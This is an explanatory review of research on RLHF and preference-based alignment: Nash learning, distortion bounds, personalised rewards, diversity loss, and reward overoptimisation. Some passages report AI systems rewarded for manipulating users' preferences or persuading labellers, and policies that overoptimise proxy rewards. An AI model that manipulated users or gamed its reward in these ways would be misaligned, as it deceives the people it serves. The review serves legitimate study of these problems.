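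Training works much like ordinary RLHF. In one version, Nash-MD, the current policy generates one response and a mixture of the current and starting policies generates another. The preference model estimates the probability that the first response would be preferred, and this estimate is the reward in a policy-gradient update. Munos and colleagues tested this on summaries of Reddit posts and proved that it converges when the policy is a table of probabilities. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves convergence under a more realistic description of the policy and applies a practical version to language models.

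### How much average utility each method can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how badly a method can fail people on average, which is a more modest question than whether it serves every group. They compare the best average utility that any permitted policy could achieve with the average utility of the policy that the method produces. The method's distortion is the largest ratio of the first to the second over all populations. A distortion of 2 means that, in the worst case, people get half the average utility they could have had.

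Gölz and colleagues give each person a utility between 0 and 1 for each response. People compare responses noisily, following the Bradley–Terry model with their utilities multiplied by a number $s$ that is the same for everyone. (The paper writes $s$ as β, but it is unrelated to the KL coefficient.) The larger $s$ is, the more reliably people choose the response they prefer. The researchers analyze one prompt at a time, let the policy be any distribution over responses, and assume that each method finds its exact optimum with unlimited data.

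The central quantity is

$$d(s)=\frac{s}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-s}}{1-e^{-s}}.$$

If people choose their favourite over their least favourite 99% of the time, $s$ is about 4.6 and $d(s)$ is about 2.34.

No method can guarantee a distortion below $d(s)$ when each person supplies one comparison and there are many possible responses. In the kind of population the proof constructs, about 2.3% of people might get a utility of 1 from one special response and 0 from every other, while the rest get 0 from the special response and 0.01 from every other. At $s$ = 4.6, the minority's strong preference for the special response offsets the majority's weak preference against it, so every comparison splits 50–50. The special response has 2.34 times the average utility of any other, but the data don't distinguish it from the others. If people supply several comparisons each, the bound still applies to any method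 that rarely picks a response that loses to all the others, including RLHF and Nash learning.

| Setting | RLHF and DPO | Nash learning |
|---|---|---|
| No limit on KL divergence | Between about $s$ (for large $s$) and $d(s)^2$ | $d(s)$ |
| KL limit, responses drawn independently | Can grow exponentially with $s$ | $d(s)$ |
| KL limit, pairs drawn in a correlated way | No upper bound | $d(s)$ |

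Nash learning is therefore as good as any method can be by this measure, because the best permitted policy is one of the opponents it has to at least match. RLHF without a KL limit could lose a factor of up to 5.5 at $s$ = 4.6.

The exponential result arises when a response that dominates the comparison data is rare under the reference model. Suppose there are three responses, A, B and C. Almost everyone loves C and slightly likes A, while a tiny minority loves B. Because C dominates the comparison data, the rewards of A and B depend almost entirely on how each does against C. With the right group sizes, B's few firm supporters make it do slightly better against C than A does, so B gets the higher reward even though A has far higher average utility. This would be harmless if the policy could choose C. But if the reference model almost never produces C and divides its probability between A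 and B, a KL limit of log 2 keeps the policy from moving to C while still letting it put all its probability on B.

This is a worst case that requires comparison data very different from the reference model's own output. Gölz and colleagues leave open how well RLHF does when the two match, as they roughly do when labellers compare samples from the model about to be trained. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) examines this mismatch and studies a version of RLHF that limits the size of the learned rewards. Its subtitle, "RLHF Is a Decent Utilitarian Aligner", is much more favourable to RLHF than the earlier paper's, though Haghtalab is an author of both.

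A high average utility can also hide a group that gets nothing. Suppose 55% of people get a utility of 1 from coffee and 0 from tea, and the other 45% get the reverse. Nash learning always suggests coffee, for an average utility of 0.55. No single policy can achieve a higher average, so the distortion is 1, the best possible value, even though the tea drinkers get a utility of 0. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) analyzes groups within the population instead of the population's average.

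### Giving PPO a different reward

Defenders of PPO can accept almost all of this. PPO needs a number for each sampled response and works the same way wherever the number comes from. If one reward for everyone is too crude, developers can add the user, $u$, as an input:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x,u)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x,u)\,e^{r(x,u,y)/\beta}.$$

The policy can then suggest coffee to coffee drinkers and tea to tea drinkers. Since everyone can have their first choice, the cycle among the three groups and the conflict between Borda and Condorcet no longer matter. Max-min RLHF shows PPO working with several reward models.

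Experiments support part of this reply. *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (2026) trained separate reward models for groups of labellers, which fitted each group's preferences better. The work is preliminary. It measured accuracy on known preferences but did not test the text a policy trained on these rewards would generate.

*Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) trained policies with a version of GRPO that compares each reward with past rewards from the same cluster of users instead of with the group average, so that one cluster's typical scores do not set the standard for another. With Qwen3 and Gemma models of several sizes, this version learned faster and reached higher average rewards than GRPO on content recommendation and on writing to stated preferences. Language-model judges also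 preferred its output. These were controlled tasks with the differences between users built in, so the results show little about how well the method would find such differences in real use. They are evidence against the idea that all the damage happens before optimisation starts, because the gain came from changing how the algorithm processed the rewards.

Training a separate reward model for each user becomes impractical when there are millions of users. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) instead proposes training one model that infers a new person's reward function from a few of their comparisons. It assumes that each person's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model and that people weigh a shared set of features differently. Other systems combine several learned rewards. *Global Federated Learning Strategies for Building Efficient Personalized Models* (2026)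 describes one, MiCRo, in which a router adjusts the weights of the reward components to the user's context. The paper also notes that most such work assumes one party can collect everyone's preference data, which privacy rules often prevent.

Sometimes the hidden context is the instructions that labellers followed. Siththaranjan and colleagues studied a public dataset in which half the comparisons were about helpfulness and half about harmlessness. They trained reward models on it and tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The figures below show how often each model scored the harmful answer above the safe one, and how often its scores matched people's judgments about which of two ordinary answers was more helpful.

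| Reward model | Preferred the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, range of scores, cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The last model learns a distribution of scores for each response instead of one number. The distribution is wide where the two sets of instructions conflict, and the cautious version scores a response by the bottom 1% of its distribution. This halved the rate of harmful choices but lowered accuracy by 2 points. The model was trained without labels showing which instructions lay behind each comparison. The test covered only reward models, so it doesn't show how a policy trained on them would behave.

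Personalisation does not resolve some of the earlier objections. A single answer often has to serve many people, as when a model drafts a public notice or follows one policy on which requests to refuse. Someone must then still choose a rule for combining their preferences, such as Borda or max-min. Adding up or comparing different people's rewards also still requires a common scale.

Multiple objectives pose a similar problem, because PPO optimises a single number and someone has to set the weights. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) proves that RLHF improves welfare when the objective is stable and the reward matches it. When the right weights vary from one use to the next, training on a single set yields less welfare than an idealised system that keeps a wide range of responses and chooses among them once the weights are known.

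### Whether preferences are the right target

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) criticise what they call the preferentist approach, and their criticism would apply even if every person had a perfect reward model. The approach combines four ideas: people act roughly to satisfy their preferences, rational agents maximise expected utility, an AI system is aligned with one person when it satisfies that person's preferences, and it is aligned with many people when it satisfies their preferences in aggregate. RLHF relies on at least the first idea, since it assumes that a reward function describes people's choices well.

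One objection from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues is that some values have no common measure. A person who cares about both honesty and kindness may have no settled view of how much of one is worth how much of the other when choosing between a blunt and a gentle answer to a question about a frightening diagnosis. They still have to pick one on a labelling form. If such people split evenly, the Bradley–Terry model gives the two answers equal rewards, just as it would if nobody cared which answer they got. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest representations that leave some options unranked, such as utilities with several dimensions or with a range in place of a single value.

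Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that preferences are not basic, because people construct them from reasons and from concepts such as honesty or cruelty. A reward model learns the resulting choices without those reasons. Choices are also imperfect evidence of preferences, because framing, loss aversion and limited attention affect them in systematic ways that the Bradley–Terry model treats as random noise. This is difficult to correct. They cite a result by Armstrong and Mindermann that one cannot tell from behaviour alone whether a person is pursuing their preferences or acting against them, even when favouring simpler explanations.

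They propose that AI systems follow normative standards suited to their social roles, instead of preferences. A general-purpose assistant would try to meet standards for a good assistant that the people affected have negotiated and agreed on. Different systems could follow different standards, with no need to combine everyone's preferences into one ranking.

This proposal is at least partly compatible with PPO, because labellers can judge which of two answers better meets an agreed standard, and a reward model can learn from those judgments. InstructGPT's labellers already worked from written instructions about helpfulness, truthfulness and harm. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that current practice confuses judgments about a particular norm with judgments of what people prefer all things considered. The jailbreak experiment gives an example of the resulting harm, in which merging judgments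 of helpfulness and harmlessness into one score produced a reward model that chose the harmful answer a quarter of the time.

This compromise does not answer their deeper objection. They think reward learning suits only narrow tasks where people are willing to trade their values off against each other, and better labelling instructions do not make incomparable values comparable. But they do not present a trained system that does better. Their argument is deliberately broad and sets out a research agenda more than a tested method.

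### Preferences that the system can change

All of the methods so far treat a person's preferences as fixed. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Carroll and colleagues study preferences that change, partly because of the AI system itself. Reinforcement learning usually describes a task with states, actions and a single reward function. Their model includes a set of possible reward functions, and the system's actions can affect which one the person holds. The same event can then be good by the person's earlier standards and bad by their later ones.

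Suppose a tea drinker gets 1 unit of satisfaction a day from suggestions of tea and none from suggestions of coffee, but a week of coffee suggestions would change their tastes so that they get 2 units a day from coffee. Over 30 days, suggesting tea gives 30 units, while suggesting coffee gives nothing for 7 days and then 46 units over the other 23. A system that maximises satisfaction as the person feels it at the time will suggest coffee, although those suggestions are worthless by the person's original tastes.

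Scoring everything by the person's original tastes would remove that incentive, but the system would then keep serving tea to someone who had come to like coffee for good reasons of their own. Carroll and colleagues compared eight natural definitions of alignment for such cases and found that each either permitted undesirable influence or was too risk-averse to be practical.

In RLHF, the incentive to change users' preferences depends on the length of the interaction that training rewards. Liu and colleagues explain that many RLHF methods treat each prompt as a separate problem. A policy trained that way receives no reward for changing what a user will want next week, though it can still be rewarded for an answer that persuades labellers while they are judging it. The incentive is stronger when developers train on long conversations or on satisfaction measures they collect over weeks.

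Personalising the reward does not protect users against a system that changes their tastes, because a reward that tracks their current tastes encourages the system to change them. The KL penalty gives little protection, since a small change in what an assistant recommends could have a large effect on someone who consults it every day.

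## Whether narrower outputs come from the objective or the data, and whether they are a failure

Language models often give less varied answers after training on human preferences. The KL-regularised objective could be the cause, because at a small β it can make a model almost certain to give an answer that only a modest majority of annotators prefer. But the annotators may favour similar answers when they make comparisons, in which case an objective that represented their preferences better would still narrow the outputs. Users may also want some of this narrowing.

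### What researchers have measured

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, compared versions of LLaMA 7B that summarise Reddit posts. They fine-tuned one version on human-written summaries, then produced another by training it further using PPO, with β = 0.05 and a reward model based on about 64,000 comparisons. For each of 500 posts, they sampled 16 summaries from each version. They measured variety in wording by counting distinct word sequences, and variety in meaning by comparing numerical representations of the summaries. They also counted how often sentences from different summaries implied or contradicted each other.

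The PPO model's summaries of a given post varied much less in wording and meaning than the supervised model's, though a third measure of variety showed no clear difference. The gap in variety was smaller across summaries of different posts. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the PPO model's summaries, so the loss of variety came with better quality. Initial tests on general instructions found no meaningful difference in variety. Kirk and colleagues think this may be because their measures suit short outputs.

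Opinion surveys allow a more direct comparison with people. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) asked nine models 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research polls. They compared the probabilities each model gave to the options with the answers of the American public and of 60 groups within it. A score of 1 means the two distributions match exactly, and choosing a neighbouring option lowers the score less than choosing a distant one. The table compares davinci, a pretrained model, with text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF.

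| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Income below $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

The later model matched every group less well than the earlier one did, and the groups it matched best were more liberal and richer. On most questions it gave over 99% of its probability to one option. Its answers came close to the most common views of liberals and moderates but did not reflect the disagreement within both groups. Prompting the models to answer as members of a particular group helped only modestly.

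A model can score well just by spreading its probability evenly. Suppose people split 40, 30, 20 and 10% over four ordered options. A model that gives each option equal probability scores 0.83, while one that always gives the most popular answer scores 0.67. This may be why ada, one of the smallest of the nine models studied, matched moderates best, at 0.822. A high score for a pretrained model is therefore weak evidence that it has learned what people think. The finding that text-davinci-003 concentrates its probability on single options is firmer, since it does not depend on the score.

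Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern in other models in *Position*, a paper on how AI systems can serve people with different values. They compared answers using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two distributions match. On questions about global opinion, the distance between the model's answers and Americans' answers rose from 0.37 for the pretrained Llama 2 13B to 0.53 for the aligned version, and from 0.36 to 0.52 for Gemma 7B. For comparison, the distance between Americans' and Japanese people's answers was 0.26. The aligned models had gone through different kinds of fine-tuning, so the increase does not isolate the effect of preference training.

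These opinion results describe models from 2024 or earlier, but researchers have measured creative writing on models from 2025. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested systems including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet. In one example, a model was asked three separate times for a story beginning "Without a goodbye". All three stories opened with a woman called Elara vanishing and leaving her side of the bed cold.

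Zhang and colleagues also asked published checkpoints from successive training stages of Tulu 3, a 70-billion-parameter model, to continue poems. Semantic diversity, the average dissimilarity in meaning between two outputs, was 45.4% for the pretrained model and 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning. It fell to 10.8% after preference training, which used DPO instead of PPO. Each stage roughly halved diversity, so human preferences cannot account for the whole loss. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* also reports that supervised and reward-based training affect diversity differently, depending on whether one measures the next token's probabilities or the finished text.

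However, supervised fine-tuning does not always make a model's outputs less varied. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) compares a model's outputs with a target set of texts, and uses the term "mode collapse" only when the outputs are more alike than the target texts are. By that standard, some models' outputs were too varied, and fine-tuning could bring the variety closer to the target's whether it started too high or too low. A fall in diversity from 45% to 21% might therefore be an improvement or a loss, depending on how varied good poems are.

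### Whether the comparisons already reward sameness

Zhang and colleagues blame the preference data for much of the narrowing. People tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process, and psychologists have documented this tendency in many settings. If labellers share it, they will favour the more conventional of two equally good answers. Zhang and colleagues call this typicality bias and add it to the reward, using the reference model's log-probability as a measure of how conventional a response is:

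$$r(y)=r_{\text{true}}(y)+\alpha\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y).$$

Here α is the strength of the bias. (It has no connection with the α in Soft Preference Learning.) Putting this reward into the target distribution gives

$$\pi^*(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\gamma}\;e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta},\qquad \gamma=1+\frac{\alpha}{\beta}.$$

Without the bias, γ is 1 and the target keeps the reference model's proportions between equally good answers. The bias increases the more common answer's share. Suppose coffee and tea are equally good suggestions, coffee has a probability of 70% under the reference model, and α is 0.5. Coffee's probability under the target is then 78% at β = 1 and 99.4% at β = 0.1. The bias comes from the data, but the objective determines how strongly it affects the target, because γ depends on α divided by β.

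To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses for correctness and overall helpfulness. They collected 6,874 pairs in which both responses answered the same prompt and had the same correctness rating, and found that the more probable response tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. They estimated α at 0.57 using probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 using probabilities from GLM 4.5, each with a margin of 0.07.

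This is good evidence of an association, but two equally correct responses can differ in quality. The more probable one may also be clearer or better organised, in which case part of α would reflect real quality.

The estimate also doesn't quite match the formula, because Zhang and colleagues measured log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response. For one-token answers these are the same, and an α of 0.57 gives γ = 6.7 at β = 0.1. For two responses of 100 tokens each, the same per-token effect becomes a coefficient of 0.0057 on the total log-probability, and γ is only 1.06. On that reading, the measured bias would strongly sharpen a choice between two drinks but would hardly explain why long stories resemble each other.

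If the bias is real, collecting more comparisons of the same kind will not remove it because, as *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* points out, even a perfect estimate of what labellers prefer includes their preference for conventional text. Whether this preference is a mistake is less clear. A labeller who likes the Elara story better than an odder one has reported a real preference about a single story. The problem appears when someone asks for ten stories, and a comparison of two responses does not measure how similar a response is to the others the model would give.

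### How much variety a different prompt restores

Zhang and colleagues propose Verbalized Sampling, a remedy that needs no training, in which the user asks the model for several responses and their probabilities, for instance five jokes about coffee and how likely each one is. They reason that a narrowed model gives its most typical answer to any prompt, which is a single familiar joke when the prompt requests one joke but a varied set when it requests a distribution.

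In creative writing, the method increased semantic diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. When Tulu 3 wrote poems after preference training, the method kept about 67% of the pretrained model's diversity, while an ordinary request kept 24%. Larger models gained more than smaller ones. The probabilities Claude 4 Sonnet gave for naming each of the 50 American states closely followed how often the states appear in a large collection of web text. An ordinary request mostly produced California and Texas.

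Asking for several answers at once may explain much of the gain. Zhang and colleagues included a plain request for a list in a test where human raters scored how different pairs of outputs were, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Task | One answer per request | List | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

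The list accounts for nearly all the improvement on jokes, but little of it on poems and almost none on stories. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that Verbalized Sampling did no better overall than asking a model for all the answers it could think of. On simple questions with many valid answers, 100 answers from GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the possibilities with the plain request and 87.2% when the request also asked for probabilities. For Llama 8B, the figures were 92.4% and 93.8%.

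These results show that preference training leaves much of a model's variety intact and mainly changes what it produces when asked for one answer. They do not identify the cause of the narrowing, because a different prompt could recover the lost variety whether the cause was typicality bias or a small β.

### How a KL penalty can preserve diversity

A theoretical result seems to contradict the claim that the KL penalty causes collapse. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) studies a task that involves no human preferences. A small transformer must find a route between two points in a 100-point network. The model receives a reward of 1 for any valid route and 0 otherwise, and many pairs of points have several valid routes.

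Without a penalty, the model reached 100% accuracy on the training pairs, then kept losing variety until it produced only one route per pair. Its accuracy on new pairs also fell. All valid routes earn the same reward, so the variety is lost through chance. If the model gives two valid routes 50% each and happens to sample the first, the reward of 1 makes it slightly more likely to sample that route again. Wang and colleagues prove that, once the model no longer takes invalid steps, its expected distance from an even spread over the valid steps never decreases.

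Their proof covers basic policy-gradient training, which subtracts no baseline from the reward. GRPO would stop this particular drift at perfect accuracy, because when every response in a group earns a reward of 1, every advantage is 0 and the policy doesn't change. Before that point, the policy can still drift by chance toward one valid route.

With a KL penalty, the policy converges to the starting model's probabilities multiplied by an exponential of the chance of success. If the starting model already knows several routes, the penalty keeps them all in use. If the starting model rarely takes a valid step, the penalty also limits how likely that step can become. Wang and colleagues found that a stronger penalty gave more distinct correct routes but lower training accuracy, and they conclude that the penalty preserves diversity when the starting model is reasonably capable.

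The two claims about the penalty are compatible because Wang and colleagues compare the policy with one trained without a penalty, while Xiao and colleagues compare it with the division of opinion among people. On the 80–20 drink prompt at β = 0.1, the policy has a one-in-a-million chance of choosing tea, which is higher than it would be with no penalty but far below the 20% share of people who prefer tea.

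When Kirk and colleagues increased the KL penalty in their summarisation runs, the summaries became less varied and generally worse, which neither claim predicts. In theory, a larger penalty brings the target closer to the supervised model, which was more varied. The most likely explanation is that these runs ended some way from their targets, so the optimiser also contributed to the narrowing.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

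An experiment to separate the effects of the data and the objective would have to vary them independently. Researchers could start from one reference model and train two reward models, one on ordinary comparisons and one on comparisons corrected for typicality. They could make this correction by choosing pairs so that the preferred and rejected responses are, on average, equally probable under the reference model. They would then train policies on both reward models at β = 1 and β = 0.1.

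Two kinds of prompt would tell the causes apart. On the first, both drinks are equally good and the reference model suggests coffee 70% of the time. On the second, 80% of people really prefer coffee and the reference model is even. With α = 0.5 before the correction and 0 after it, the theory predicts the following probabilities of coffee:

| Comparisons | β | Equally good, reference 70–30 | People split 80–20, reference even |
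|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 78% | 80% |
| Ordinary | 0.1 | 99.4% | 99.9999% |
| Corrected | 1 | 70% | 80% |
| Corrected | 0.1 | 70% | 99.9999% |

Correcting the data would fix the problem on the first prompt but have no effect on the second, where only β matters. If the trained policies matched these predictions in none of the four cases, the optimiser would be the cause.

Three studies have each done part of this experiment, but none varied the bias and the objective together. Wang and colleagues varied the penalty under a reward with no human bias. Kirk and colleagues kept the reward model fixed and replaced PPO with best-of-16, which draws 16 summaries from the supervised model and keeps the one with the highest reward. Across different posts, its summaries were at least as varied in wording and meaning as the supervised model's, which suggests that the reward model alone does not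 explain PPO's loss of variety. But best-of-16 is also more limited in how far it can shift the model's outputs, since it can make a response at most 16 times as likely as before, and PPO has no such limit. Zhang and colleagues measured the bias in existing comparisons and the diversity of existing checkpoints.

Developers can try to broaden a model's outputs without first knowing whether the objective or the data narrowed them. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, attributes mode collapse to alignment objectives that concentrate on a narrow set of preferred responses, yet most of the remedies it lists change the data. One of these, DivPO, selects training examples so that good but rare responses are kept. A different method reweights the objective to favour unusual answers.

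### Which kind of variety to ask for

Whether a narrow policy has failed depends on what it should produce. Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three ways a model can be pluralistic.

An Overton-pluralistic model includes the whole range of reasonable answers in its response. Asked whether a city should ban cars from its centre, it would set out the main positions and the reasons for each. A steerably pluralistic model adopts a perspective on request, so it could answer the same question as a shopkeeper or an environmental campaigner would. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a given population does. If 60% of the city's residents support the ban, the model supports it in 60% of its responses.

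Preference matching resembles the third standard, which suits simulation best. Zhang and colleagues had models play people whom someone tries to persuade to donate to a charity. Verbalized Sampling brought the spread of donations closer to that of real participants. A model that always gave the typical amount would be useless for this. Variety can also help when the goal isn't to represent opinions. The same researchers fine-tuned small models on 1,000 mathematics questions written by larger models. Questions from ordinary prompting lowered average accuracy from 32.8% to 30.6%, while questions from the most varied version of their method raised it to 37.5%.

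For a factual question, all three standards allow a single answer. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as correct if someone can verify it conclusively or if an overwhelming majority of people from different backgrounds agree with it. By that definition, losing the Zuma answer is not a failure.

Even in matters of taste, matching the population is often a poor way to serve an individual. If 80% of users prefer coffee and the model suggests coffee 80% of the time at random, 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of users get the drink they prefer. Always suggesting coffee would satisfy 80%. A model that adapted to each user's taste (steerable pluralism) could satisfy everyone, and one that offered both drinks (Overton pluralism) would include everyone's preferred drink. Collapsing to coffee is a failure compared with either, but it beats preference matching when the model makes a single suggestion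 to an unknown user.

Giving the majority's answer every time is much harder to defend on a contested political question. If opinion on gun control is split 55–45, such a policy misinforms users about the split and presents one side as settled. Sampling answers in proportion to opinion would tell some users that stricter laws are right and others that they are wrong, without telling either group about the other answer. Sorensen and colleagues suggest the Overton standard for advice, partly because considering several judgments encourages deliberation. This standard can create false balance if the range of answers includes views with little evidence behind them, and someone has to decide which answers count as reasonable. The steerable standard fits better when a user wants help with a speech for one side.

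The Overton standard also changes how to interpret measurements of diversity. Lake et al. (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, argue that most of the apparent loss of diversity is harmless and arises because aligned models drop irrelevant and unhelpful text and give longer responses that combine the content of several samples from the pretrained model. A pretrained model might argue for the car ban in one sample and against it in the next. An aligned model that explained both sides every time would have lower diversity between samples, even though each user would see more views.

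This explanation works well for advice and information. It doesn't fit ten stories about Elara, because no single story contains the others, and it doesn't fit a multiple-choice survey, because a model cannot combine the options. PPO can produce Overton-pluralistic answers if labellers reward them, and a policy that gives nearly the same response every time would then still represent a divided public. Sorensen and colleagues warn that people's preference for assertive answers may discourage such responses.

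### When disagreement is error and when it is opinion

The 37% disagreement that Slocum and colleagues reported is not unusual. In the summarisation data that Kirk and colleagues used, people disagreed with each other about 30% of the time on Reddit posts and 34% on news articles. Sorensen and colleagues object that RLHF fits an average preference and so treats human variation as "noise instead of signal".

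Some disagreement between labellers is noise. Suppose labellers compare two summaries, one of which misstates the post, and each labeller misses the error and prefers that summary 25% of the time. The reward model learns odds of 3 to 1 in favour of the accurate summary. If the reference model gives both summaries equal probability, a policy at β = 1 would give the false summary 25% of the time, as often as the labellers prefer it. At β = 0.1 the odds become 3 to the tenth power, or about 59,000 to 1, and the policy almost never gives the false summary. Favouring the majority works here because the errors are independent and most labellers are right.

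Now suppose the comparison is between a formal and a chatty reply to a message of condolence, and 25% of people always want the chatty one. The odds are the same, so the chatty reply also disappears at β = 0.1, but this time a quarter of people lose the answer they wanted.

Two randomly chosen labellers would differ 2 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 37.5% of the time in both cases, so the rate of disagreement cannot distinguish them. Researchers could distinguish them by asking the same person about the same pair twice, with enough time in between for the person to forget their first choice. People would contradict themselves 37.5% of the time in the first case, as often as they disagree with each other, and never in the second. Real data will lie somewhere between, and the gap between the rate at which people disagree with each other and the rate at which they contradict themselves would indicate how much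 of the disagreement is a stable difference between people. Neither rate can be calculated from a dataset with one label per pair.

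## Whether the KL penalty protects against errors in the reward model

Developers justify the KL penalty mainly as a way to keep the policy near the kind of text that the reward model learned from, where its scores still track what people want. This reason is unrelated to disagreement among people.

If the KL penalty does not protect against errors in the reward model, the result is reward overoptimisation, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while the true quality of the responses falls. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

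### How true quality rises and then falls

Measuring true quality throughout training would take a very large number of human judgments, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a model in place of people. Their "gold" standard was InstructGPT's reward model, which has 6 billion parameters. They used it to score 100,000 pairs of responses and labelled the higher-scoring response in each pair as the preferred one. They then trained smaller proxy reward models on 90,000 of these pairs, optimised policies against the proxies, and used the gold model to measure how much the policies had actually improved.

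They optimised in two ways. One was PPO, with no KL penalty in most runs, and the other was best-of-n, which keeps the highest-scoring of n responses. Both times the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these curves fitted the gold scores:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{PPO}}=d\,(a-b\log d).$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the method and the reward model. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d=a/2b$, and the gain falls to zero at four times the peak's KL divergence. The PPO curve peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$, and the gain falls to zero at 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence. The PPO formula cannot be exact near $d=0$, because its slope there is infinite. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about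 10 nats.

PPO needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same gain, so a KL limit that is safe for one method may be unsafe or needlessly strict for another. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached peak performance at almost the same divergence, although the larger one gained less.

Random noise in the proxy explains only part of this. If the proxy reward is the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, the expected true gain is the proxy gain multiplied by the true reward's share of the proxy's variance. If noise accounts for half of the variance, a proxy gain of 2 brings an expected true gain of 1. The expected true reward therefore rises more slowly than the proxy but never falls. Gao and colleagues conclude that the fall they observed must come from a different kind of noise or error.

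### The penalty compared with stopping early

If the penalty protected against errors in the reward model, it would give the policy a higher gold score at the same distance from the starting model. Gao and colleagues tested this by varying the penalty in PPO runs where the policy and the proxy each had 1.2 billion parameters. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved. A penalised run levelled off at a point that an unpenalised run also passed through, so the penalty affected the gold score much as stopping early would.

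At the same KL divergence, penalised runs in this experiment had higher proxy scores than unpenalised runs but no higher gold scores, so the gap between proxy and gold was larger. This may be because penalised runs come closer to the target distribution, which has the highest expected proxy reward of any policy at its KL divergence from the reference model.

This result comes from one pair of model sizes, and Gao and colleagues warn that it could be particularly sensitive to training settings. They also note that PPO's limit on each update slows the policy's movement away from the starting model. This indirect limit seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit KL penalty did, and they could not explain why.

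The result is compatible with Zheng and colleagues' finding that a KL penalty gave PPO lasting stability, because a penalty that only limits the policy's distance from the reference model would still stop it from drifting.

### What later work confirmed and revised

Overoptimisation also occurs in methods without a separate reward model, such as DPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the overoptimisation formula for PPO to these methods, using GPT-4's judgments to measure quality. The formula's fitting error was half that of a simple quadratic in the KL divergence. Correcting the training objective for response length changed the trade-off between divergence and quality, but it did not stop the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

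Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They assume that the true rewards of different responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, no policy can then gain more than

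$$\Delta\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the probability that a response is a candidate answer to a given prompt.

This formula comes from two limits. First, a policy that diverges by $K$ nats from one that ignores the rewards can raise the average of a normal variable by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. The second limit comes from the data. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ suit the prompt, and the policy can do no better than pick the best of those. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm in the formula, further divergence cannot increase the true reward.

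The KL budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. With ten times as many comparisons, this upper bound would justify raising the budget by about 2.3 nats. Aouad and colleagues also construct a procedure to show that such gains are achievable, and it would justify about half that increase.

They tested the formula with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. Their largest dataset had 300,000 comparisons, 300 for each of 1,000 prompts. The formula explained 97 to 99% of the variation in true gains. However, they optimised with best-of-n and policy tilting instead of PPO. Policy tilting reweights responses toward higher proxy rewards. The bound also explains why gains stop, but explaining a decline requires a further assumption about the errors, because a policy that has run out of useful information could simply level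 off.

### Catastrophic Goodhart

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the protection depends on how common extreme errors are. They write the proxy reward as $U=V+X$, where $V$ is true utility and $X$ is the error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a value $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential $e^{-kx}$, and light-tailed otherwise. For example, normal distributions are light-tailed, and the distribution of large incomes is heavy-tailed.

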